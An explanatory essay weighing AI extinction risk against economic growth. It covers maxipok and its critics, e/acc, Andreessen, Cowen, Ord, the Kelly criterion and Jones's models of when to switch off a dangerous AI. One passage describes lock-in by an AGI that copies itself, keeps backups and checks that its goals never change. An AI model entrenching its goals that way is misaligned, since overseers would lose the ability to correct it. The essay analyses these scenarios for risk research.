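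The authors also ask readers to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. The guaranteed years seem at least as good to them, which suggests that the best possible experience isn't a thousand times better than the best moments people have now. But people may be unable to imagine that experience, and human brains didn't evolve to feel as much joy as possible. The authors are undecided about this defense, but they think the dichotomy fails even if the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than the rest.

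### Divided resources and uncertainty

Different groups might divide the resources of space between them. If one group fills its territory with valorium and another doesn't, the future could have any value from almost nothing to the maximum, depending on how much each group controls. Giving groups with better values a slightly larger share could improve the future without changing the probability of catastrophe.

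This argument works best if there are few groups. If thousands of groups each had an independent chance of using their territory well, their successes and failures would average out. Most futures in which humanity survived would then have a similar total value, which is close to what maxipok depends on. But people could still change the average by influencing which values were common when the groups divided up space.

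MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty about whether civilizations converge, whether value has a limit and how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest. If some plausible theories imply dichotomy and others don't, averaging their predictions gives many futures in the middle. Suppose someone is 90% confident in dichotomy, and an action would make surviving futures 1% better if dichotomy is false. If both possibilities have equal stakes, the expected improvement is 0.1%. That is worth about as much as reducing existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point, so even high confidence in dichotomy doesn't make trajectory impact negligible.

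A defender of dichotomy could say that if the best futures are vastly better when dichotomy is true, that possibility should dominate the decision. *Beyond Existential Risk* responds that this reasoning has no stopping point. Someone who gives extra weight to the theory that the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest should give even more to the theory that they are 100,000 times better, or ten billion. The expected value could end up larger than any finite number. This is a fair reply, but Bostrom's argument about tiny reductions in risk has a similar weakness, and so could any attempt to improve the far future.

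### Whether smaller changes last

Maxipok might still hold without dichotomy if the effects of everything except catastrophe eventually fade. Wars, dictatorships and changes in values may make no difference in a million years, however important they seem at the time.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a narrower rule than maxipok, one that maximizes the chance that human-originating civilization survives. That rule would give people little reason to work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), since an AI that killed every human could still continue the civilization humans started. Some advocates of faster AI development similarly argue that AI replacing humanity wouldn't be an astronomical loss.

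The paper rejects the premise that smaller changes fade. It argues that lock-in this century, in which civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely as extinction, and it describes two ways lock-in could happen.

People could assign an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, to enforce a constitution forever. Unlike a human government, an AGI could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places, and compare later versions with the original to check that its goals had not changed. The first division of space among settlers could also last indefinitely if a group can defend its star system against a much stronger attacker. The vast distances favor defenders, who could also create protective dust clouds or threaten to destroy the resources an attacker wants.

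A short-lived advantage could therefore have permanent effects. In the paper's example, a dictator secures power for ten years, uses that time to find ways to stay in power for another 20, and gains access to AGI within those 20 years.

Neither mechanism has a real precedent, so the probability of lock-in is a matter of judgment. An AI with stable goals would keep learning, and new information might change how it interpreted an old constitution. Even if lock-in is likely, people have to know which actions will improve the outcome that gets locked in. Predicting whether a policy will make the next billion years 1% better is at least as hard as predicting whether it will prevent extinction.

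### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The main reply to the critique comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who objects in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* to calling maxipok false at all. He argues that it is a heuristic, so people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics they might reasonably use. The world-government example shows that maxipok can go wrong, but he also wants practical guidance on finding better actions. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi offer useful suggestions but don't show that following them would work better than following maxipok.

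Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker form of dichotomy more plausible, in which most lock-ins that have predictable long-term effects and steer civilization away from the best outcomes might leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. These lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes themselves, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. He accepts some exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

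Bostrom's description of maxipok as a rule of thumb supports this reply. A rule of thumb can also be easier to agree on, since rival governments might cooperate to avoid extinction even if they could never agree on which values should govern space. But Bostrom also called existential risk "a dominant consideration" for impersonal altruists, and the critique succeeds against anyone who treats reducing it as the only goal that matters. A sensible user of the heuristic would make an exception when an action would improve safety slightly but cause a large and permanent loss.

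Cotton-Barratt's earlier essay *Beyond Maxipok* proposes pursuing good reflective governance as well as survival. He uses the term for decision-making that is wise enough for people to notice their mistakes and keep improving how they decide. He roughly accepts that futures are either great or much less valuable. He argues that a great future requires avoiding catastrophe in the next few centuries, but also many correct decisions that civilization is very unlikely to make by chance.

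The essay advises against committing to any particular system now, because nobody knows exactly what good reflective governance requires. A thoughtful dictatorship could also be stable but still miss what is valuable. In the meantime, society can become more truthful and cooperative, which makes a good system more likely later. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* applies this idea to AI and gives higher priority to systems that help people reason, cooperate and reflect.

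### What the critique changes for AI

Two AI deployments can be equally safe and still differ in value. Suppose each has a 90% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If one company controls the technology, the surviving future is worth 60. If many countries share control, it is worth 66. A follower of maxipok has no reason to prefer either, but shared control adds 0.9 × (66 − 60) = 5.4 in expected value, which is its trajectory impact. To gain as much through safety alone, the company would have to raise the chance of survival from 90% to 99%.

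MacAskill and Assadi therefore want people concerned with the long-term future to work on "grand challenges", which they define as events where the surrounding decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%. For AI, these include deciding which values the first transformative systems have, who controls them, and what rights digital minds receive. They also suggest requiring governments to reauthorize major treaties periodically, so that early mistakes don't become permanent.

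Timing matters for the same reason. An international agreement to slow AI development could give people longer to decide what they want before anything becomes permanent. If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay that made surviving futures even 0.1% better would gain many thousands of times more value than it lost, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same.

But delay can also make the outcome worse. Suppose ten years of safety work would reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, but would also give an authoritarian government time to catch up and influence what becomes permanent. Deploying now has an expected value of 0.90 × 100 = 90. Waiting has an expected value of 0.91 × Kx, which is less than 90 if Kx is below about 98.9. A permanent loss of just over 1% of the future's value would therefore cancel the benefit of the extra safety.

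## Why growth maximizers treat delay as the main loss

By Bostrom's arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by one part in a hundred million. A growth maximizer might refuse the same delay even if it lowered the risk by ten percentage points. Much of the difference comes from whether one assumes growth compounds forever or eventually levels off. The rest comes from e/acc, Andreessen and Cowen giving catastrophe less weight than Bostrom does, each for different reasons.

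### Competition and successors in e/acc

Verdon, the founder of e/acc, is a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google before starting Extropic, which develops hardware for generative AI (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and bayeslord describe civilization as a system that learns through competition. Companies, states and other groups compete for resources, and those that find better uses for energy tend to get more of it.

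Verdon and bayeslord borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher to argue for leaving this process alone. By their summary, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If all companies are alike, competition has nothing to select. They expect regulation to slow adaptation because it makes companies more alike.

They also expect regulators to fail. A regulator predicts the effects of a new rule with a simple model, but society is chaotic, and information gets lost on its way up a hierarchy. Total surveillance wouldn't solve the problem, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to models that humans can understand. And if the people at the top of a hierarchy become corrupt, everything below them suffers.

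The worry about corruption is the most convincing part, and Bostrom has a similar worry about any authority strong enough to monitor everyone. But the difficulty of control doesn't justify speed. If society is too chaotic for anyone to predict the effects of a pause, it is also too chaotic for anyone to predict the effects of releasing a superintelligence. Some restrictions also work without a detailed model of society. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without having to steer the world economy.

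A more specific flaw in the argument from variance is that it assumes a failed company mainly harms itself. Selection improves a population because the failures disappear while the others carry on. But if 100 companies each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone, the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. More experiments then mean more danger, and nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

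Another reason Verdon and bayeslord worry less about extinction is that they don't need the survivors to be human. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that everything revolves around the Earth. They argue that humans would never have existed if every species before us had been afraid of evolving into something else. In a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), Verdon said the movement was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us."

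Counting AI civilizations as successors to humanity can change whether deploying an AI seems worth the risk. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity, and in three-quarters of those cases it goes on to build a growing civilization of its own. Someone who regards any such civilization as a success sees only a 5% risk of failure. Bostrom could accept nonhuman successors too, but he would count the full 20% if these machines had no conscious experience.

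Verdon and bayeslord reply in the e/acc notes that nobody needs to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligence, because conscious minds will outcompete it. They base this on their suggestion that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, but they give no evidence for it. If they are wrong, energy use could keep growing for billions of years with no conscious beings to benefit.

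### Andreessen on lives lost to delay

Andreessen argues in his manifesto that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder." His examples of preventable deaths include those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. In January 2026, his firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast about the manifesto.

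He also cites a finding by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technologies create. If that ratio holds for AI, a company that gives up $1 billion by postponing a product costs everyone else about $49 billion. A government that looked only at the company's losses would greatly underestimate the cost of delay.

Andreessen's main historical example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for the United States to build 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the country didn't do so. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He calls the result perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

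Nuclear power is a reasonable example of the harm caution can do. But a reactor accident harms a region, and engineers can study it and design a safer reactor. No one could try again after an existential catastrophe. By Nordhaus's figure, a company captures 2% of the benefits of its product. It may also bear only a small part of the harm, in which case it has too little reason to be careful. And if people are to blame for deaths caused by delaying a life-saving AI, they are also to blame for deaths caused by releasing a deadly one too early.

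Andreessen never estimates the probability of such a release. He writes that "all the machines work for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology, which amounts to assuming almost no chance of losing control. The catastrophe he fears is stagnation. He argues that societies, "like sharks, grow or die," because without growth people fight over what already exists until society collapses. He says growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Since developed countries are losing population and resources have limits, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth.

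Even if he is right about stagnation, a pause on advanced AI need not end growth, since economies grew for two centuries without it. He would need to show that growth from every other technology is about to run out, or that a pause on AI would spread to other technologies.

### Cowen's sustainable growth

Cowen starts from the ethical problem that nearly every policy helps some people and harms others, and there is no agreed way to add up the results. In an essay on *Stubborn Attachments* for Cato Unbound, he looks for a comparison that almost everyone can accept and settles on societies with very different levels of wealth. Denmark today is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930 for virtually everybody. If much richer societies are better, he argues, people should favor the higher rate of sustainable growth that produces them. His measure of wealth is broader than GDP and includes leisure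 and the condition of the environment.

Small differences in growth matter because they compound. Cowen writes that if the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans would have ended up with Mexico's standard of living. If a country grows two percentage points faster each year, after 55.5 years its income will be three times what it would otherwise have been.

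Since these gains arrive late, the argument depends on a low discount rate. At 3% a year, well-being 55.5 years from now would count less than a fifth as much as well-being today. Cowen accepts discounting for money but not for well-being, or at least not enough to outweigh a much better future. He and Bostrom agree on this point.

Cowen treats the human rights that limit his rule as absolute. In the Foresight Institute talk *Stubborn Attachments*, he had in mind a few basic prohibitions, such as the one on torture. It's unclear what such rights imply for a risky technology. A right to life that forbids any action that might kill an innocent person would forbid driving. If the right permits small risks, it needs a threshold for how small they must be, and Cowen's theory doesn't provide one.

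Extinction would end growth, so a rule that demands sustainable growth ought to give extinction risk a lot of weight. Cowen partly agrees. In the Foresight Institute talk, he conceded that existential risk far outweighs growth over extremely long timescales, but said he was working with more modest ones. Elsewhere he has guessed, half jokingly, that humanity has 700 or 800 years left. Early versions of the book discussed existential risk, but he cut those sections as more thinkers took up the subject.

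This modest horizon is hard to reconcile with another part of Cowen's argument. In a review also titled *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) points out that Cowen claims only some finite chance that growth will continue forever. Hanson replies that if the chance is tiny, a policy devoted to it will almost certainly look like a huge mistake later. Also, if a small chance of endless growth is enough to make growth the priority, it makes extinction an enormous loss too, and Cowen can't dismiss extinction on the grounds that civilization will probably be short.

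Hanson also questions whether total growth will keep making individuals richer. It has done so over the past few centuries, but a technology that let the population grow very quickly could allow the economy to grow without raising individual incomes. If people could copy digital minds in seconds, the economy might double every month while the average mind earned barely enough to pay for its own computer. We could not use Cowen's comparison of Denmark with its past to judge whether that society was better.

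Cowen's main worry about the argument is that progress might be mean-reverting, meaning that gains tend to disappear over time. He writes in Cato Unbound that lasting benefits would then be an illusion. Delay would also do little lasting harm, because the gains it postponed would have faded anyway.

### What a ten-year delay loses

Suppose output grows by 2% a year, value rises in proportion to output, and a pause stops growth completely for ten years. When growth resumes, the world stays ten years behind. Output in every later year is lower by:

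1 − 1/1.02^10 ≈ 0.18

Nearly all the value lies in those later years, so the pause reduces the value of the future, V, by about 18%. Suppose going ahead without a pause carries a risk r of extinction that the pause would eliminate. Going ahead then has an expected value of (1 − r)V and pausing has a value of 0.82V, so going ahead is better whenever r is less than 18%.

A pause on AI wouldn't stop the rest of the economy from growing, so the loss depends on how much AI would have added. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 3%, waiting ten years for it makes later output about 9% lower. If it would raise growth to 10%, later output is 53% lower. By this reasoning, a growth maximizer who expects 10% growth should accept a less than 50% chance of humanity surviving AI rather than wait ten years.

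The calculation gives such extreme answers because most of the value comes near the end. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. If it grows at that rate until civilization ends, half of all the value it ever produces comes in the last 35 years, whether civilization lasts 1,000 years or 100,000. A ten-year pause does so much damage because it removes ten years of growth from that final period.

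Now suppose instead that growth continues at 2% for 500 years and then stops. By that time output is about 20,000 times what it is today, and it stays there. A ten-year pause still makes people 18% poorer than they would have been for most of those five centuries. Then the delayed economy reaches the same ceiling, ten years late, and the gap closes for good. The table shows how much of the future's total value the pause loses, which is also the highest extinction risk worth taking to avoid it:

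| Total length of the future | Value lost to a ten-year pause |
|---|---|
| 500 years (growth never levels off) | 18% |
| 750 years | 3.3% |
| 1,000 years | 1.8% |
| 10,000 years | 0.1% |
| 1 million years | 0.001% |

Once growth levels off, a longer future makes haste less important. Someone who expects civilization to last a million years should tolerate about 18,000 times less risk than someone who expects it to end when growth does. Andreessen and the founders of e/acc appeal to a future among the stars, but a long future helps their case only if growth continues for most of it. Cowen's guess that civilization will last 700 or 800 years suits growth maximization much better. If it lasts 750 years, avoiding the pause would justify a risk of about 3%, even though growth stops two-thirds of the way through.

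### Physical limits to growth

The world uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If that grew by 2% a year, it would match all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 460 years and the sun's entire output in about 1,550. After 2,800 years it would match the output of 100 billion suns, roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way. But the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody from Earth could have reached most of those stars by then.

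Andreessen's energy goal would run into the first of these limits. He wants to raise everyone to the energy consumption of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. An American uses about 10,000 watts, so at a thousand times that rate, eight billion people would need 80,000 trillion watts, nearly half the sunlight that reaches Earth. The 50 billion people he hopes for would need almost three times as much energy as Earth receives from the sun. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, which would make the planet uninhabitable, so most of this growth would have to take place in space.

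Growth in space is slower in percentage terms. Ord suggests that a civilization spreading through space might grow with the cube of time. Its growth rate after t years would then be 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. A ten-year delay would make such a civilization about 3% smaller after a thousand years but only 0.003% smaller after a million. Ord adds that growth might follow the square of time, which is slower still, if each new star system supplies a fixed stock of resources instead of a steady flow.

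Economists can reply that value can grow without a matching rise in energy use. Andreessen makes this point by citing the designer Buckminster Fuller, who thought technology would do more and more with less and less until it could do everything with nothing. Better medicine and software do create value without using more energy. But if energy use stops growing and the economy keeps growing at 2% a year, then after a thousand years each unit of energy has to produce 400 million times as much value. This defense is also less useful to e/acc, since its founders judge a civilization largely by how much free energy it captures.

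The physical limits don't rule out several more centuries of rapid growth. Anyone who cares mainly about those centuries can accept the limits and still regard delay as a great loss.

### Whether progress brings the end closer

The calculations above assume that a pause doesn't change when civilization ends. But as Ord argues in the essay for Forethought, faster progress loses its benefit if it also brings the end forward. Suppose all progress moves forward by δ years. Let v₀ be the value of a year now and v₁ the value of a year at the end. Ord derives two approximations for the change in the future's value:

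- If the end date is fixed, the change is (v₁ − v₀)δ.
- If the end moves forward along with everything else, the change is −v₀δ.

Ord considers the case where faster progress also brings humanity's end sooner, and compares it to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song. Faster progress wouldn't change when an asteroid hits or a supervolcano erupts, but it might hasten nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources, or a slow build-up of bureaucracy.

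Ord thinks this problem went unnoticed because economists usually model progress as continuing forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. He says this reminds him of a Ponzi scheme, in which each group of investors is paid with money from the next and the debt never comes due.

A growth maximizer doesn't have to prove that the end date is fixed. If q is the probability that it is, the expected change from advancing progress is:

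q(v₁ − v₀)δ − (1 − q)v₀δ = (qv₁ − v₀)δ

This is positive if q, the chance of a fixed end date, is greater than v₀/v₁. If the final years are ten times as good as the present, q has to exceed 10%, and if they are 20,000 times as good, it has to exceed only one in 20,000.

That is a good defense of progress in general, but a weak argument for taking risks with AI. In the formula, faster progress changes only the date of a catastrophe, but rushing AI could also make one more likely. Even with a fixed end date, advancing progress by ten years adds at most ten years at the final level. In a long future with a plateau, that is the same tiny fraction as before.

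### Accelerationist replies

An accelerationist could object that Ord's formulas describe a single step forward, while accelerationists want to make progress permanently faster. Ord analyzes this separately as a "speed-up," in which people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A speed-up can be much more valuable than a single step. If the end date is fixed and value rises linearly from zero, a permanent 1% speed-up makes the whole future 1% more valuable, which is as good as raising the chance of survival from 90% to 90.9%.

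On a long plateau, though, a speed-up adds very little, because the final years are hardly better than the average. If progress causes the end, a 1% speed-up makes the future about 1% shorter and less valuable. Ord also warns that many apparent speed-ups would have happened later anyway. Farming began independently in at least five places, so the first farmers probably only brought it forward. If several companies are close to building advanced AI, the first to finish could also only be bringing it forward.

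Accelerationists also deny that standing still is safe. Verdon and bayeslord call holding civilization in a static equilibrium "a recipe for catastrophic failure", and Andreessen makes the same claim when he writes "grow or die". Ord grants that his argument doesn't show stasis to be better than progress. A stagnant society might be less able to respond to a pandemic or keep the peace between its factions. That is a reason to want some minimum rate of growth, but it doesn't explain why a society that is stable at 3% should risk extinction to reach 10%.

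A stronger version of the argument is that growth itself makes people safer. An answer in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* refers to Leopold Aschenbrenner's work on this possibility. Ord also allows that moving forward by a year could be worthwhile if it lets civilization skip a year's worth of danger, even if progress eventually causes the end. Anyone who argues this way accepts that the probability of catastrophe matters and is debating which policy lowers it, much as Bostrom does.

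In the Forethought essay, Ord suggests advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, such as moral and institutional progress before dangerous technologies. The blockchain developer Vitalik Buterin has a related proposal called d/acc, for defensive or decentralized acceleration. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he contrasts island powers, which could value freedom and openness, with the peoples of the Mongolian steppe, who had to conquer or be conquered. Technologies that make defense easier would put more of the world in the islands' position.

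Verdon debated Buterin in March 2026 on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), where the hosts summed up e/acc as the view that "progress is the only path forward." A central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration. The e/acc argument about control implies that nobody knows enough to choose the right technologies in advance. This argument has some force because many technologies help both attackers and defenders. An AI that finds security flaws, for example, can be used to fix them or to exploit them. But choosing can still be better than not choosing, even if some of the choices are bad. Governments already choose between technologies when they fund vaccines and restrict nerve agents.

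Someone who wants the fastest progress can still support slowing down. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, puts it as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl hardened public opposition to new nuclear reactors, and an early AI disaster could have a similar effect. Suppose rushing ahead has a 30% chance of causing an accident that leads governments to ban advanced AI for ten years, and a two-year pause would prevent it. Rushing then has an expected delay of three years, so even someone who cared only about speed should choose the pause.

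## How much extinction risk a gain in growth can justify

Even people who care only about growth have to decide how much risk of losing everything they would accept for more growth. The economist Eli Dourado raised this question with Cowen in a 2019 Cato Unbound discussion of *Stubborn Attachments*. Dourado imagined an action with a 50% chance of instantly tripling the world's wealth and a 50% chance of destroying civilization. It would raise expected wealth by 50%, but Dourado expected Cowen to reject it.

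The problem with the bet becomes clear if people keep taking it. Each round multiplies expected wealth by 1.5, so ten rounds multiply it by about 58. But civilization survives only if it wins all ten rounds, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. All of the expected gain comes from that unlikely case, in which the world ends up 59,049 times as rich.

Dourado didn't think Cowen could reject every gamble with a terrible worst case, since that would make growth nearly impossible. As one compromise, he suggested applying maximin only to gambles that might annihilate civilization and judging the rest by expected wealth. Another was to count each extra dollar for less as the world gets richer, as economists often do for individuals, and he asked Cowen how to decide how much less. He also wondered whether the answer depends on aliens. If the universe contains many civilizations, losing this one might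 be more like losing one life among many, and perhaps people should worry less about the risk.

Cowen, in *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility*, admitted that his book doesn't solve the problem. He thought real conflicts between growth and safety were rarer than thought experiments suggest, because better institutions improve both. But he gave extinction special weight, and said he would refuse to play double or nothing with the current galaxy at odds of 51 to 49. His refusal is weak evidence of how cautious he is, because the bet's expected gain is only 2% and even a slightly risk-averse person would turn it down.

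### The Kelly criterion

Another reason to refuse doesn't depend on anyone's taste for risk. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) considered a gambler who has an edge and can bet as often as he likes. Staking everything on each bet maximizes his expected capital, but he will go broke with probability one if he continues indefinitely. Kelly calculated how much the gambler should stake for his capital to grow fastest in the long run.

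Suppose he wins an even-money bet with probability q and stakes a fraction f of his capital each time. His long-run growth rate per bet is:

q × log(1 + f) + (1 − q) × log(1 − f)

This is largest when f = 2q − 1. At odds of 51 to 49, he should stake 2% of his capital.

If the gambler could stake only part of his capital on Dourado's bet, the same method would give a stake of a quarter of his capital each time. A win would then multiply his capital by 1.5 and a loss would multiply it by 0.75, so one of each would leave him 12.5% richer. After 50 wins and 50 losses, he would have about 360 times his starting capital. Someone who staked everything each time would very likely lose it all within the first few rounds.

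The Kelly criterion maximizes the average logarithm of capital. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, any chance of losing everything makes the average minus infinity, and no possible gain can compensate. A bettor can avoid this by staking only part of their capital, but building a superintelligence that might kill everyone puts all of humanity at stake. "Maximize growth" is therefore ambiguous about extinction risk. Someone who wants the highest long-run growth rate should refuse any avoidable chance of extinction, while someone who wants the largest expected economy should accept one whenever the odds are good enough.

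Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. In another of his examples, the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, so he should simply maximize his expected winnings. The argument from repetition is weaker if humanity gambles on building superintelligence only once. It is stronger against a policy of taking every such gamble.

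The criterion also fails if people apply it literally to civilization. Some background risk of extinction always remains, so every option has an average logarithm of minus infinity, and the rule can't rank them. The natural fix, which is nearly the same as maxipok, is to choose the option with the best chance of survival and consider growth only when two options are equally safe.

### Double or nothing with the Earth

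Cowen offered a version of the 51-49 bet in January 2022 to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to effective altruism. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Cowen asked whether utilitarians should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about its expected total. Bankman-Fried felt strongly that they should.

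Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried was willing to play. When Cowen pointed out that repeated play would probably leave nothing, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence." After ten rounds, there would be about a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths, and otherwise there would be none. The expected number of Earths would be 1.22.

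In March 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, quoted the judge's description of him as someone willing to flip a coin on whether life on Earth continued. Risk neutrality doesn't permit anyone to spend customers' money, so the fraud doesn't refute it. But such a coin flip would risk the lives of billions of people who haven't agreed to it.

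A follower of maxipok would refuse this bet too, because it lowers the probability of an OK outcome from 100% to 51%. This is awkward for Bostrom, who derived maxipok from a risk-neutral form of utilitarianism that would accept it. In MacAskill and Assadi's formula, if one Earth is worth 1, the bet has an existential impact of −0.49 and a trajectory impact of 0.51 × (2 − 1) = +0.51. A risk-neutral utilitarian adds them and gets +0.02, while a follower of maxipok counts only the −0.49.

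Bankman-Fried assumed that the two Earths in his bet could never interact, a condition that supports Bostrom's position. Without it, people from the first Earth might have settled the second anyway, so winning the second would be worth less than it seemed. Likewise, an AI that only lets people settle space sooner doesn't double the value of the future. The bet is therefore a poor model of deploying AI early, unless early deployment would make the future permanently better.

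### When to switch off a dangerous AI

In a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), and a later journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), the economist Charles Jones studied how much extinction risk people should accept for higher living standards. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year the AI has a probability δ of killing everyone. Once society switches it off, consumption stays forever at the level it has reached. For simplicity, Jones treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once.

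Expected welfare is then:

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first term is the chance of survival. N is the population, ρ is the discount rate, c₀ is today's consumption, and u(c) is the value to one person of a year of life at consumption c. Being dead has a value of zero.

Running the AI for another year risks losing u(c) with probability δ. In return, consumption rises by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. Society should keep the AI running until the two are equal, which happens when:

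u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a common estimate that preventing one death is worth about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's consumption of $40,000. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

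How rich that is depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If today's consumption counts as 1, matching Jones's estimate of six gives these formulas:

- With log utility (γ = 1), u = 6 + ln(c). Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.69, without limit.
- With γ = 2, u = 7 − 1/c. The first doubling adds 0.5 and the next adds 0.25, and no amount of wealth can raise the value of a year above 7.
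- With γ = 3, u = 6.5 − 1/(2c²), so the limit is 6.5.

The table shows how long society should run an AI that raises growth to 10%, and the total extinction risk it would accept by doing so. The rows for 1% and 2% are Jones's, and the other two apply his formula:

| Yearly risk from AI | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% risk | 11 years, 5% risk | 5.7 years, 3% risk |
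| 1% | 40 years, 33% risk | 4.5 years, 4% risk | 2.4 years, 2% risk |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 10% risk | 0.9 years, 1% risk | 0.5 years, 0.7% risk |
| 2% | Never start | Never start | Never start |

At a yearly risk of 1%, someone with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction to make the survivors 55 times richer. Someone with γ = 2 would stop using the AI once consumption had risen by 57%. At a yearly risk of 2%, society should never turn the AI on, because a year of life is already worth six years of consumption, which is more than the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) of 5.

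With log utility, making the AI safer increases the total risk that society accepts. Halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% raises the total from 33% to 50%, because society then runs the AI more than three times as long. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63%. This depends on consumption growing 10% a year for centuries, which faces the same physical limits as any other forecast of endless growth.

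Jones's log utility leads to the opposite conclusion from Kelly's logarithm because it treats extinction as a finite loss, whereas Kelly's gives losing everything a value of minus infinity. Jones sets the value of death at zero and the value of a year of life today at 6, so enough consumption can outweigh the loss from extinction.

Jones's model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about AI. With γ = 2, a person with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would turn on the AI if the yearly risk were below 4%. The threshold is 1.7% for the average American and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice the average. By this reasoning, the wealthy people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious. Jones (2025) noted in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* how much risk log utility allows,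 and suggested that perhaps entrepreneurs are not very risk-averse.

### Why the size of the future cancels out

Jones's rule for when to stop depends on neither the population, N, nor the discount rate, ρ. If the population is a thousand times larger, extinction kills a thousand times as many people, but the higher consumption also benefits a thousand times as many. A lower discount rate likewise gives more weight to both the future lives at risk and the future gains. On this model, someone who expects civilization to last a billion years should accept the same risk as someone who expects it to last a century.

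The length of the future matters in Bostrom's calculation because he compares a permanent loss from extinction with a temporary loss from delay. In Jones's simple model, forgoing AI is also a permanent loss, because consumption never grows again without it.

Houlden (2024) relaxes this assumption in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. Houlden lets the economy grow at 2% a year when the AI is off, and spreads the growth and risk over time. In one case, with nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth when the AI is on and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from about 31% to 14%.

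For log utility, we can derive how the stopping rule changes. If g₀ is the growth rate without AI, society should stop when the value of a year of life reaches:

(g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ

The first term is smaller than before because AI adds only eight percentage points of growth instead of ten. The second appears because extinction would also destroy the growth that people could have had without AI. At a discount rate of 5%, the expression equals 7.6, and society should run the AI for 16 years. At 1%, it equals 6, the value of a year of life today, so society should never turn the AI on. Population still cancels out, but giving more weight to the distant future now makes people more cautious.

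### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model also includes ordinary growth of 2%. Society now chooses once whether to deploy AI permanently or never, and any extinction happens immediately. Jones calculates the highest extinction risk worth taking for an AI that raises growth to 10%, and for one that causes a "singularity" that makes everyone infinitely rich at once. He also considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

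| Curvature | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

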